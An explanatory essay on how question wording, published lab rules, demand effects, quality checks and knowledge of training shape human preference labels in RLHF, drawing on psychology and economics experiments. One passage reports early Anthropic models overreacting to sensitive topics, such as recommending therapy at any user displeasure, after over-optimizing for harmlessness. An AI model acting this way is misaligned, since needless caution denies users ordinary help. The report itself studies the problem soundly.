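Researchers tried three ways of influencing raters. In one experiment, they showed raters each path's partial return or regret on screen, without telling them to use it. This tests how far people can be influenced, but the method isn't practical, because a developer who already knew the correct rewards wouldn't need feedback to learn them.

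In another experiment, raters learned to calculate one of the measures, practiced using it to choose, and received corrections. In a follow-up, people trained in the delivery game and then judged paths in a space game with different rewards.

The last approach changed only the question. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgments by partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgments by regret. They repeated this approach in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit, where they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to try to encourage judgments by change in expected return.

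The table shows how often raters chose the path that the target measure favored. The last column reports the researchers' main test, which compared how well the target preference model predicted the two groups' choices.

| What changed | Target measure | Raters (changed / control) | Control | Changed | Significant shift toward target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
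| Measure on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| Question only | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
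| Question only | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |
| Question only, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | No |
| Question only, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | No |

Changing only the question, to ask about immediate outcomes, moved raters toward partial return in just one setting, and by much less than training did. Asking about decision-making did not move them toward regret in either version of the game. One reason may be that most raters already judged by regret when asked the neutral question, which left less room for an increase.

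A question can also have an effect that its author didn't intend. In the game with tunnels, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" made regret predict raters' choices significantly better, but had no significant effect on how well change in expected return predicted them. The researchers had chosen the wordings for the first game by proposing several and voting on the most promising, without checking how ordinary raters would understand them. Other wordings for the same targets might have worked better.

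Even the successful change of question was tested on only nine people per version, after the researchers excluded 33 of 60 recruits for poor comprehension or inattention. The statistical tests compared hundreds of individual choices, but each person made about 50 of them, so one or two people with unusual habits could account for much of a ten-point difference.

Training had larger effects, but it also changed the question. Raters trained on partial return, for example, were asked which path had "the highest score so far". It's therefore unclear how much of the shift came from the lessons and how much from a question that spelled out what to calculate. Training toward regret failed in the new game, where raters trained this way reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained on partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret-trained raters were tired from learning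 a harder calculation and then a second game.

The researchers then used an algorithm to learn rewards from each set of choices, and measured how often those rewards led to nearly optimal driving. In the game without tunnels, both new questions gave better results than the control question. The improvement from the regret question is hard to explain, because that question had hardly changed the raters' choices. The researchers compared these results by eye, without a statistical test, and with so few raters the improvement could be due to chance.

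Getting raters to follow a formula more closely also didn't guarantee better rewards. In the delivery game, labels from raters trained to use partial return led to worse driving than the control labels. The researchers traced this at least partly to a shortage of pairs in which one path ended early, which the partial-return algorithm needs. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of that kind improved the results.

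For a single chatbot reply, these measures mostly coincide, so the experiments matter more for AI agents that work through many steps. But raters can separate outcomes from decisions even in the flight example. Suppose an assistant without internet access guesses a fare of $317 and happens to be right. Raters asked about the outcome should favor that reply, but if asked about decision-making, they should favor the reply that admitted it couldn't look up the fare. A developer who wants to discourage lucky guesses needs to ask about the decision and check that raters understood the question that way.

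### The rules that AI labs have published

When OpenAI's contractors labeled training data for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. If a user asked for something dangerous, a contractor following these instructions could prefer a detailed answer during training and a refusal during the evaluation.

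The researchers were still exploring how to train the model to refuse some requests, and worried that it might learn to refuse harmless ones too. They also revised the instructions during the project as they found confusing passages and better understood what they wanted to measure, so labelers at different stages may have answered slightly different questions, even within the training data.

Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness data in separate tasks. In the red-team task, which supplied the harmlessness data, raters chose the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that many early models then overreacted to sensitive topics, for example by recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

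The researchers attributed the problem to over-optimizing for harmlessness, which they thought was unsurprising given how they collected the data. Beyond the first turn, the models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request looked like. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training partly solved the problem. The instruction affected which conversations took place as well as how raters judged them.

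Some newer projects still publish detailed rules. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which covers models that handle both images and text, has raters score helpfulness from 0 to 3 and tells them, "Do not factor in any safety concerns". A response that lacks detail gets a 0 even if it raises a valid safety issue. Anthropic's raters had to choose the more helpful and honest reply. Both projects call the result helpfulness, but a reward model trained on both sets of ratings would combine answers to different questions.

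The leading labs have disclosed less about how raters should settle such conflicts. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers publish about their training data, found no statement of how OpenAI ranked its objectives for GPT-4 and later work. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) examined OpenAI's public reports and product documents from 2017 onward and concluded that the company had disclosed too little about RLHF for outsiders to evaluate the values in its systems. In 2026, Lambert's textbook still uses the InstructGPT instructions as its well-known example of instructions for raters.

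## What raters think the requester wants

Even detailed rules leave gaps, which raters can fill by guessing what the requester wants. A rater who can't decide between two replies may pick the one the requester seems to favor, because the requester pays for the work and decides whether to accept it.

A cue about the requester's hopes changes a label only if the rater notices it, guesses from it which answer the requester wants, feels inclined to give that answer (or its opposite), and is able to do so. Researchers have studied each of these steps, mostly outside AI, and at least one of them often fails.

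### From a cue to a changed answer

Martin Orne brought demand characteristics to wide attention in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962). In one of Orne's demonstrations, participants received about 2,000 sheets of sums. They were still adding five and a half hours later, when the experimenter gave up. People kept going for hours even when the instructions told them to tear up each sheet they finished. Orne concluded that participants want to be "good subjects", so they assume a competent researcher must have a good reason for the task and try to help the study succeed.

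Corneille and Lush (2023), in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, divide participants by what they know, what they want and what they do about it. A participant may guess the hypothesis correctly, wrongly or not at all. Anyone with a guess may go along with it or resist. If the guess is wrong, a helpful participant will push the results away from the hypothesis, while a resistant one may accidentally support it. In a labeling project, a rater who sees dozens of refusals in a row might conclude that the company wants fewer of them when it wants more.

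Participants correctly guess a study's purpose less often than researchers tend to fear. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) had people complete short political experiments and then pick the purpose from a list of six or seven. Without any help, 33% chose correctly, about twice the rate of random guessing. In two experiments where the instructions stated the purpose, the share rose by only 14 and 19 percentage points, which means many people failed to identify a purpose they had read minutes earlier.

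These figures may be too low, because people don't always admit what they know. Corneille and Lush cite a study in which researchers told participants the hypothesis at the start, and none admitted knowing it in an interview afterward. Orne had already noted that participant and experimenter both have an interest in the participant appearing naive. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) reports that nobody guessed what the study was about when 21 people who had written essays with a chatbot were asked. This is evidence that they didn't know only if they answered candidly.

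Most people will do what a researcher wants if the request is explicit. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) had about 1,000 online workers play a simple money game twice. The second time, the instructions added that players would "do us a favor" by giving or investing more, or less, than they normally would. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change, and 5% did the opposite.

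Participants who give the response they think a researcher wants may be reporting what they actually experienced. Corneille and Lush distinguish people who fake a response from people who deliberately imagine the expected experience and people who produce that experience without realizing they are doing so. In one experiment they describe, participants were asked whether a sample of distilled water contained salt. It contained none, but about 30% later said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt. A rater who expects a new chatbot to sound warmer might likewise find its replies warmer, in which case a reminder to answer honestly would not help.

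### What remains when the experimenter is absent

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal studied how researchers' expectations influence participants. In an experiment from the early 1960s, student experimenters asked people to rate how successful the people in neutral photographs looked. Rosenthal led some experimenters to expect high ratings and others low ones. All of them read the same instructions aloud, but those who expected high ratings got higher ones. In 1978, Rosenthal and Donald Rubin summarized 345 studies of such expectancy effects.

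Corneille and Lush describe a later example, a 2012 replication by Doyen and colleagues that tested whether cues about old age make people walk more slowly. Participants walked slower or faster depending on which the experimenter expected.

In a laboratory, tone of voice, facial expression and small reactions to an answer can convey these expectations. Raters who work through a web page don't get these cues. Mummolo and Peterson point out that Rosenthal considered automated experiments among the least likely to produce demand effects. They also cite a study that changed the apparent race and gender of the researcher in an online consent form, with no discernible effect on the results. The physical presence of other people can matter more. De Quidt and colleagues cite experiments in Sierra Leone in which the presence of a white foreigner distorted how much money people gave away, but also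 a study in which an actor who delivered the instructions for a group game tried to influence the players and failed.

Raters in labeling projects don't see or hear the researcher, but they can still pick up the researcher's expectations from written communication. A researcher who expects the new model to be more honest may choose example pairs in which it is. That expectation may also affect how the researcher answers raters' questions in the project chat room, which labels they correct, and which raters they keep. Such contact can continue for months, while most of the online experiments lasted minutes.

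Outsiders can seldom check for such influence. Klein and colleagues (2012) looked at the method sections of experiments in two psychology journals and found that they usually gave little or no detail relevant to experimenters' expectations.

### Measuring demand by adding more of it

A researcher can't observe how people would have behaved without any hint of the study's purpose. De Quidt and colleagues therefore deliberately push participants in opposite directions. If these pushes are at least as strong as any hidden one, the undistorted answer must lie between the two results.

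The table shows results from a game in which each person decides how much of $1 to give to a stranger. The researchers used two kinds of message. The mild one read, "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will" give more, or less, than they normally would. The strong one told participants that they would do the researchers a favor by giving more, or less.

| Message | Average gift when pushed toward less | Average gift with no message | Average gift when pushed toward more |
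|---|---|---|---|
| Mild: "We expect" | 31.8 cents | 31.3 cents | 38.2 cents |
| Strong: "do us a favor" | 25.1 cents | 28.2 cents | 43.4 cents |

If the ordinary instructions contain a hidden hint that generosity would please the researchers, people who read that the researchers expect less will give no more than they would have given without any hints. People who read that the researchers expect more will give at least that much. The average without any hints should therefore be between 31.8 and 38.2 cents based on the mild messages, and between 25.1 and 43.4 cents based on the strong ones. The average with no message, 31.3 cents, is just below the mild range, but the gap is small enough to be chance.

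The researchers repeated this in 11 tasks, with about 19,000 participants in total. The two mild messages produced results 0.13 standard deviations apart on average, and in most tasks the difference was not statistically significant. The strong messages produced an average gap of about 0.6 standard deviations.

The method can also put bounds on a difference between two groups. In one task, people earned points by pressing two keys alternately for ten minutes. A payment of one cent per 100 points raised the average score by 541 points. For the lower bound on this effect, the researchers compared paid people they had asked to work less with unpaid people they had asked to work more. For the upper bound, they reversed the requests. The mild messages gave a range of 530 to 588 points, and the strong ones gave a range of 177 to 949. Demand could therefore change the estimate a great deal, but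 it couldn't account for the whole effect of pay on effort.

A company could do the same when it compares two chatbots. Suppose 56% of raters prefer the new chatbot under neutral instructions, 59% when told that the company expects them to prefer it, and 52% when told that the company expects them to prefer the old one. A majority prefers the new chatbot in all three cases. But if asking raters to favor one chatbot as a favor to the company widened the range to between 41% and 70%, the company could no longer rule out that the majority under neutral instructions was due to politeness.

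The bounds depend on two assumptions. The first is that the added message is stronger than the hidden cues, which is plausible for a survey but less certain for a rater who has received months of feedback. The second is that the message doesn't change what the person would choose if they weren't trying to please. This is reasonable in the money game, because the researchers' expectations don't alter what a dollar is worth. But a rater who reads "We expect raters to prefer the cautious answer" may take it as an explanation of what "better" means in this project. The two results would then reflect different questions, and the range between them would not measure how far raters were trying to please.

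Knowing what researchers want doesn't seem to fully explain how participants behave. De Quidt and colleagues found that mild messages, which stated an expectation, and strong messages, which asked for a favor, had similar effects on participants' guesses about what the study was meant to find. But the strong messages changed behavior more than four times as much. Being asked for a favor probably matters more than being told about an expectation, although participants' yes-or-no answers didn't measure how sure they were of their guesses.

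### Why the estimates disagree

Mummolo and Peterson found that telling some participants what the researchers expected to find made no detectable difference to the results on average, an even smaller effect than the mild messages would suggest. They repeated well-known political experiments in five online surveys with more than 12,000 people. One experiment tested whether people are more willing to allow a white supremacist rally after reading an article that stresses free speech.

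Newer experiments have found the same. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, revealed the hypothesis to some of 2,254 people before a money game, a moral dilemma or an exercise meant to change attitudes toward a group. Knowing the hypothesis changed what people believed about the study but not how they behaved. Nudler, Zvi and colleagues, in *Experimental Evidence That Demand Characteristics Do Not Play a Dominant Role*, studied the tendency to like things that appear alongside pleasant ones. It hardly changed when participants knew the hypothesis, or when the researchers claimed to expect the reverse.

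The broadest evidence is less uniform. In *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, Coles and colleagues combined 252 effects from 52 studies that told participants what to expect. On average, responses moved toward the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, but the predicted range for a new effect ran from 0.46 standard deviations away from the hypothesis to 0.89 toward it. If the underlying effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them move responses away from the hypothesis.

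Under a standard conversion to pairwise comparisons, the average effect would raise the favored answer's share from 50% to about 59% on a pair that otherwise splits raters evenly. The predicted range for that share would run from about 30% to 83%, so a small average gives a requester little assurance that the effect will be small on any particular task. A handful of experiments with no effect would also be consistent with this range.

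Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. De Quidt and colleagues looked mainly at how much people gave, invested or worked, while Mummolo and Peterson looked at the difference between two versions of an experiment. If a cue raises support for the rally by five points among readers of both articles, the difference between the groups stays the same, so the demand effect doesn't appear in the result. Preference labeling has no second group to subtract, so when a cue makes every rater favor cautious answers, the reward model learns from the shifted choices.

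The motive also differed in strength. In some of Mummolo and Peterson's surveys, participants could earn a $0.25 bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased the measured effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about war and by five points, a borderline result, in one about welfare. It made no detectable difference among participants from a commercial survey panel.

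The panel members also seemed less attentive. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, summarizes Gaurav Sood's resulting objection that Mummolo and Peterson may have found no demand effects simply because participants weren't reading carefully. Mummolo and Peterson themselves list inattention among the likely reasons. The explanation hardly matters to someone running a survey, since the next survey will have inattentive participants too, but it matters a lot for a labeling project because requesters select raters for careful reading. De Quidt and colleagues found that attentive members of a representative panel responded significantly more to their messages, although the difference among Mechanical Turk workers was not significant.

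Whether demand can change a conclusion also depends on how close the options are. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) imagined a dishonest researcher who asks one group, as a favor, to give higher answers and the other to give lower ones. They tested four standard findings from behavioral economics with students and two online groups. Where the true difference was substantial, these requests could not remove or reverse it. Where earlier research predicted no difference, the requests could create one in the larger online samples.

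De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review this literature in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and judge that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it. That conclusion is fair for economists, who mostly want to know whether an effect exists and in which direction. But preference datasets contain many pairs of nearly equal answers, and for these Winichakul and colleagues' results do less to rule out a false preference.

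### When the interviewer built one of the options

The closest parallel to rating a company's own AI comes from research on human-computer interaction. *"Yours is Better!"* (Dell et al., 2012) reports 450 interviews in Bangalore, India, in which people compared two pieces of technology. Participants were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the one they believed the interviewer had developed, even when the two were identical. When the interviewer was a foreign researcher who needed a translator, they were about five times as likely to prefer it. People favored the interviewer's version even when the researchers had made it obviously worse.

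If these ratios mean that the interviewer's version was chosen 2.5 or five times as often as the other, it received about 71% or 83% of the choices. In the Bradley-Terry formula, those shares correspond to score differences of about 0.9 and 1.6. The larger difference is as large as the typical one implied by the agreement among InstructGPT's contractors.

Nearly everything about the interviews made a demand effect likely. Participants were told which option the interviewer had made, answered face to face, and lost nothing by being polite. The larger ratio for the foreign researcher suggests that social distance mattered, which fits the results from Sierra Leone. An online rater who never meets the developer should feel less of this pressure. But the study also shows that the average demand effect in anonymous surveys is a poor guide to how people answer when they know the person asking has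 a stake in one option.

A labeling project most resembles the Bangalore interviews when raters know that the requester built one of the models and can tell which replies came from it. If both replies come from the same model, as they often do when a company collects training data, raters can't flatter the company by favoring its model. They could still inflate scores on an absolute scale, or choose whichever reply sounds more like what the company would want its product to say. The wish to flatter the company is more likely to bias comparisons between its model and a competitor's.

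### What paid raters know and what disagreement costs them

Many raters don't know who they work for. *Inside the AI Factory* (2023), Josh Dzieza's report for New York Magazine and The Verge, describes code names for projects, aliases for companies, and work divided so finely that workers had little idea of its purpose. Other projects are more open, as Anthropic's project was with its red-team raters.

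Hiding the client's identity should make raters less inclined to favor its product, but they can still guess who the client is and what it wants. A chatbot may name its maker in a reply, and a long run of prompts about self-harm or stock trading suggests what the company is worried about. In Corneille and Lush's terms, raters who would have known what the requester wants without secrecy may instead be mistaken about it. Their guesses will probably vary more from person to person, so the errors may partly cancel out, unless everyone draws the same wrong conclusion from the same prompts. Separate experiments test what happens when requesters state the purpose.

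Quality checks give raters a more practical reason to care about the requester's opinion. Eckman and colleagues describe two common ones, a qualifying quiz and hidden test items for which the requester already has an answer. The hidden items, often called gold questions, work well when there is a fact to get right, such as whether a photograph contains a bicycle. But when raters judge which of two replies is better, the "correct" answer is only the requester's preference.

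Suppose a project hides ten such items among the ordinary ones and requires eight matches. A thoughtful rater who disagrees with the requester on three of them will fail. The rater can either learn to give the requester's answers, which is compliance, or lose the job, which leaves behind people who agreed from the start. In both cases the remaining labels move toward the requester's view, even if nobody answers insincerely. This makes the labels unsuitable if the company wants to learn what people think.

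Having work rejected hurts workers beyond the lost payment. On Mechanical Turk, requesters commonly admit only workers with an approval rate of at least 95%, so six rejections in 100 tasks can shut a worker out of other jobs. Mummolo and Peterson chose this marketplace partly because researchers had thought that such pressure would make workers especially eager to please. The evidence for that is mixed. De Quidt and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk workers responded to their messages no more than members of a representative panel did. But the study gave neither group a reason to think that their answers would affect their approval, and raters who have already had work rejected may behave differently.

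Bonuses for agreement can change labels even when raters have no idea what the requester wants. For example, a rater might get five cents for matching another rater chosen at random. If the rater privately prefers answer A but expects 70% of the others to choose B, choosing B earns 3.5 cents on average and choosing A earns 1.5. The bonus therefore rewards predicting the common opinion, so minority views disappear from the data and agreement looks higher than it is. The closest test is Mummolo and Peterson's $0.25 bonus, which changed responses on only one platform, and not in every experiment. Their participants at least knew which answer would earn the bonus, whereas a rater who has to guess what others will choose may gain too little to bother.

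The effort of careful reading adds to all these pressures. Eckman and colleagues note that some survey respondents learn to answer "no" when a "yes" would bring follow-up questions. A rater who has to justify every unusual choice in writing has a similar reason to make the expected one. The labels alone would not show whether the rater was saving effort or trying to please the requester.

### Compliance or a sensible reading

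Raters who seem to be pleasing the requester are often just trying to understand the request. Corneille and Lush give the example of "Can you hand me the pepper?", which a sensible listener treats as a request to pass the pepper rather than a question about physical ability. Raters interpret vague instructions in the same way. When they are told only to choose the "better" reply, they have to work out what the requester might mean by "better", and they can reasonably infer this from the likely use of the labels, the examples and the corrections they have received.

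The flight example from Anthropic's instructions shows how hard it is to separate understanding from compliance. A rater who reads why the $317 reply is bad and then marks down an invented hotel rate has understood the rule. Another rater might conclude that the company dislikes numbers and mark down any reply that contains a specific number, even correct arithmetic. This rater has overgeneralized from one example, which Eckman and colleagues report happens in both surveys and labeling. Both raters are sincere. A third rater may think the invented rate is harmless but still choose the cautious reply to keep the job, and only this rater is complying in the sense that worried Orne.

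De Quidt and colleagues point out that when a researcher acts as an employer in an experiment, participants' responses to what the employer seems to want are part of the behavior under study, not a distortion, if real workers respond to their bosses in the same way. Paid rating is real employment, and a requester who writes rules wants raters to follow them. Responding to what the requester seems to want becomes a problem when it replaces a judgment the requester hoped to collect.

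When raters change a label because of something they learned about the requester, it matters what they learned. If they learned that the company counts a made-up price as a serious fault, they are probably applying a criterion, and the company can decide whether it is the right one. But raters who change their choice because the company built one of the two models have learned nothing about how good either reply is.

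## Telling raters what their labels will be used for

Raters guess less about the requester when the task description states what the labels are for. A company comparing two finished assistants might write, "Your choices will help us measure which assistant is better." A company collecting training data might write, "The assistant will learn from your choices." The question, rules and answers can be identical in both projects, but a rater who reads the second sentence may start to think about what their choices will teach the assistant.

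### Judging an answer and teaching a learner

A rater who is measuring an assistant has to decide how good its answers are, while a rater who is training it also has to consider how the labels will affect its future answers. Suppose one reply gives an excellent plan for a weekend in Atlanta but invents an air fare, and another gives a dull plan with nothing invented. A rater who is measuring the assistant may prefer the excellent plan, because the user will see the real fare when booking. A rater who is training the assistant may choose the dull plan to discourage it from inventing prices, even if both raters agree about which plan would serve this user better.

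The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for what raters want to teach the model. If the excellent plan has a score advantage of 0.5, about 62% of raters will choose it when they are only judging which plan is better. If they also want to discourage invention, and that wish counts for 1 point against the excellent plan, the difference becomes −0.5 and the share falls to 38%. The reward model then learns to score the dull plan higher.

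A rater who penalizes an invented fare more heavily to teach the assistant may correct the same fault twice, because the training algorithm already adjusts the assistant based on ratings. A developer who wants fewer invented fares may welcome the harsher ratings, but they could also lead the assistant to avoid specific details even when it knows them.

Raters who are trying to teach the AI may also exaggerate. Imagine that ten raters score a reply from 0 to 100 and the requester averages the scores. One rater thinks the reply deserves 60 and expects the other nine to average 50. An honest 60 would bring the average to 51, while a score of 100 would bring it to 55, closer to what the rater wants the AI to learn. Raters have less room to exaggerate when they only choose between two replies. Bai and colleagues counted every preference they kept as a simple win, so a rater gained nothing by reporting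 an extreme preference instead of a moderate one.

A teacher may also show the AI how it ought to behave rather than how people actually behave. In GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* (2024), the researcher Lauren Treiman gives the example of people who drive especially carefully because a self-driving car is learning from them. In a city where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that learned only from perfect driving might be more dangerous than one that had learned how people there usually drive.

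People's feedback also depends on how they imagine the learner. *People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Mark Ho and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways a teacher might use praise: as reinforcement, which leads the learner to repeat whatever earned it, or as communication, which the learner interprets to work out what the teacher means. People in the experiments, who did tasks such as training a virtual dog to follow a path to a door, mostly used praise as communication. They often praised steps in the right direction so generously that a dog interested only in praise could have collected more by walking back and forth than by going to the door.

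If a teacher gives a dog 2 points for each step toward a door and subtracts 1 for each step back, the dog gains a net point every time it steps back and forward again. It can therefore earn points forever without reaching the door. A human learner would understand that the teacher wanted them to reach the door.

Standard RLHF avoids this problem because the reward model infers scores from choices between answers and doesn't add up praise. But the reward model can't account for what a rater meant by a choice. A rater might choose the dull plan to communicate "don't invent prices", but the reward model gets only the two texts and the choice, so it might learn to favor short plans or plans without numbers.

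Users of recommendation systems teach in this way without being asked. In the GovTech article, Treiman describes swiping quickly past some videos so that the algorithm will show her fewer like them. Cen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they had built. Participants told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants told that it relied mainly on listening time. In a survey afterward, nearly half said they try to steer recommendations in everyday life, and some said they ignore content they enjoy to avoid getting too much of it. These users were shaping their own future recommendations, whereas a paid rater may never use the model trained on their choices.

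### Giving up money to teach an AI fairness

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reports the most direct experiments on telling people that their behavior will train an AI. The paper cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it racist, sexist and antisemitic language, and its account lasted only 16 hours. The experiments tested whether ordinary participants also change their behavior when an AI is learning from them, even if the change costs them money.

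The study used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 217 people online and excluded four who had seen both versions of the instructions. The remaining 213 played as responders and learned that they could return for another session within a few weeks. The researchers told 110 that their responses would train an AI and that they would encounter this AI in the later session. The other 103, the control group, heard nothing about training.

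Each participant responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half supposedly from an AI and half from other people. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted offers of $3 or less as unfair. In every round, the training group also saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI".

The training group rejected more unfair offers than the control group but treated fair offers about the same. However, these participants might have rejected unfair offers to get better ones for themselves in the later session. A second experiment with 335 people therefore added a group that trained an AI that only other participants would meet. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the group that expected to meet the AI they trained (t = −0.39, p = 0.69).

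The table compares each training group with its control group. A positive t value means the control group accepted more offers. The effect sizes, in standard deviations, are rough calculations from the published t values and group sizes.

| Training group | Unfair offers, $1 to $3 | Fair offers, $4 to $6 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, AI they would meet (110 people) | t = 2.62, p = 0.01, effect 0.36 | t = −0.55, p = 0.58, effect −0.08 |
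| Experiment 2, AI they would meet (127 people) | t = 4.67, p < 0.001, effect 0.62 | t = 3.55, p < 0.001, effect 0.47 |
| Experiment 2, AI only others would meet (107 people) | t = 4.99, p < 0.001, effect 0.69 | t = 2.08, p = 0.04, effect 0.29 |

The effect of training depended significantly on whether the offer was fair in both the first experiment (F = 8.97, p = 0.003) and the second (F = 11.43, p < 0.001). In a regression on the exact amounts, acceptance also rose more steeply with each extra dollar in the training groups. Chance could easily explain the gap between 0.36 and 0.62 for groups with the same instructions, which makes the effect on unfair offers look larger in the second experiment.

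The result for fair offers in the second experiment came mostly from the training groups accepting $4 offers less often. Many people would call a 40% share slightly unfair, so these participants may have applied a stricter standard than the researchers' cutoff. If they had simply been more inclined to reject any offer, they would also have accepted $5 and $6 offers less often, but they didn't.

Participants treated offers from the AI and from other people about equally in both experiments. Several earlier studies had found that people accept more unfair offers from computers than from people. Treiman and colleagues suggest that their participants felt little difference because they saw only an anonymous outline of a person on a screen.

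### Cameras, unknown algorithms and small stakes

The webcam picture is a weakness, because people may act more fairly when they feel watched. The team later ran a version without the picture, and according to GovTech, participants still gave up money to make the AI fairer. The picture therefore probably didn't cause the whole effect, although being told that an AI is learning from you may also feel like being watched. A demand effect is also possible, since participants might guess that a researcher who mentions training wants them to teach the AI.

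Treiman and colleagues didn't tell participants how the AI would learn. If it were trained to imitate their sense of fairness, a rejection would show it which offers people find unfair. If it were trained to keep as much money as possible, a rejection would teach it that low offers don't pay. The researchers expect people to punish more when they know the AI is trained to maximize its own money. The effect of saying "this will train an AI" therefore depends on what each person imagines the training to be. It also depends on how well they think the AI learns, which can matter in its own right.

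The stakes were also small. At the end, the researchers picked one of the 24 rounds and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was picked. If a participant received each amount equally often, rejecting every unfair offer would cost an average of 5 cents over the session. The researchers acknowledge that higher stakes might lead people to put their own earnings first.

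However, small stakes are fairly realistic for labeling work. A rater who chooses the dull Atlanta plan to teach the model usually loses no money, so even a mild wish to teach could decide the choice. A bigger problem with applying these experiments to raters is that a responder who rejects an unfair offer is its victim, while a rater who marks down an invented fare has lost nothing because of it.

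### A habit that outlasts the training

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five more experiments by the same team. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again rejected unfair offers more often when they were training an AI, whether or not they could benefit from it.

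Participants later played again, and this time the researchers told them that no AI would learn from their responses. Those who had trained an AI in the first session still rejected unfair offers more often than those who had not. According to GovTech, the sessions were two or three days apart and the first lasted about five minutes.

Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. Alternatively, the first session may have made people think about which offers were acceptable, and they kept the standard they settled on. Either way, raters who move from a training project to an evaluation project may keep rating as they did before, despite the new instructions. An experimenter who shows the same people a training description and then an evaluation description could find no difference only because the first description still affects them.

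It is less clear what participants were trying to achieve. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the project, describes a version in which the researchers told participants that nobody in the study would ever meet the trained AI. Participants behaved much as before, so a wish to help the next player can't explain their choices, though some may have imagined that the AI would be used elsewhere.

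The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. Wouter Kool, one of the three, told WashU Arts & Sciences that people may not have felt strongly obliged to make AI more ethical. The experiment might simply have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought about the future.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three later experiments in which teaching the AI to be fair conflicted with the participant's own interests. In the earlier experiments, the AI was learning to make offers, so a responder who rejected a low offer might get a better one later. In the new experiments, the AI was learning to respond to offers that the participants or other people would make in a later session.

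The financial incentive reverses for a participant who will later propose splits to the AI. If the AI learns to accept $2 out of $10, the participant can offer $2 and keep $8. Accepting low offers now is therefore the profitable plan, because it earns money immediately and trains the AI to accept low offers later.

Participants who were training the AI rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that these participants relied more on intuition than on deliberate calculation. The experiments are evidence against calculated self-interest, but a person might also reject a low offer after careful thought, because they believe that neither people nor AIs should accept one. Slow moral reasoning and quick intuition would lead to the same choices in these experiments.

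Raters who know they are training an AI won't necessarily work out what the model would learn from each label and choose the most useful one. They may instead apply their own standards more strictly. A requester who tells raters to "consider how your choice will affect the model" is asking for a calculation that the participants in these experiments seem not to have made.

### Who the trained AI will affect

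If people taught the AI fairness out of concern for others, they should act more fairly when more people depend on what it learns. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* with 161 students who played a dictator game, in which they decided how to share money with a partner who couldn't refuse.

Both partners first earned the same number of points by doing tedious tasks. The dictator then made 30 choices between two ways of splitting points. One option, which the researchers called selfish, always gave the dictator at least as much as the other. An algorithm learned from these choices and made a 31st decision in the dictator's place. The researchers paid out the algorithm's decision and one of the dictator's 30 choices, picked at random, so the training had real consequences. Participants earned about 13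 euros on average, far more than in the ultimatum games.

All the students knew they were training an algorithm. The experiment varied who would be paid according to the algorithm's decisions and whether the dictator might end up with the partner's share. The table shows how often dictators chose the selfish option, both in all 30 games and in the games where the partner would have earned more from the other option.

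| What the algorithm's decisions affected | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices, interests in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the current pair | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| Also a future pair | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| Also a future pair, with the dictator later receiving half of what the future dictator got | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, but with a 50% chance of receiving half of the future partner's share instead | 58.7% | 48.4% |
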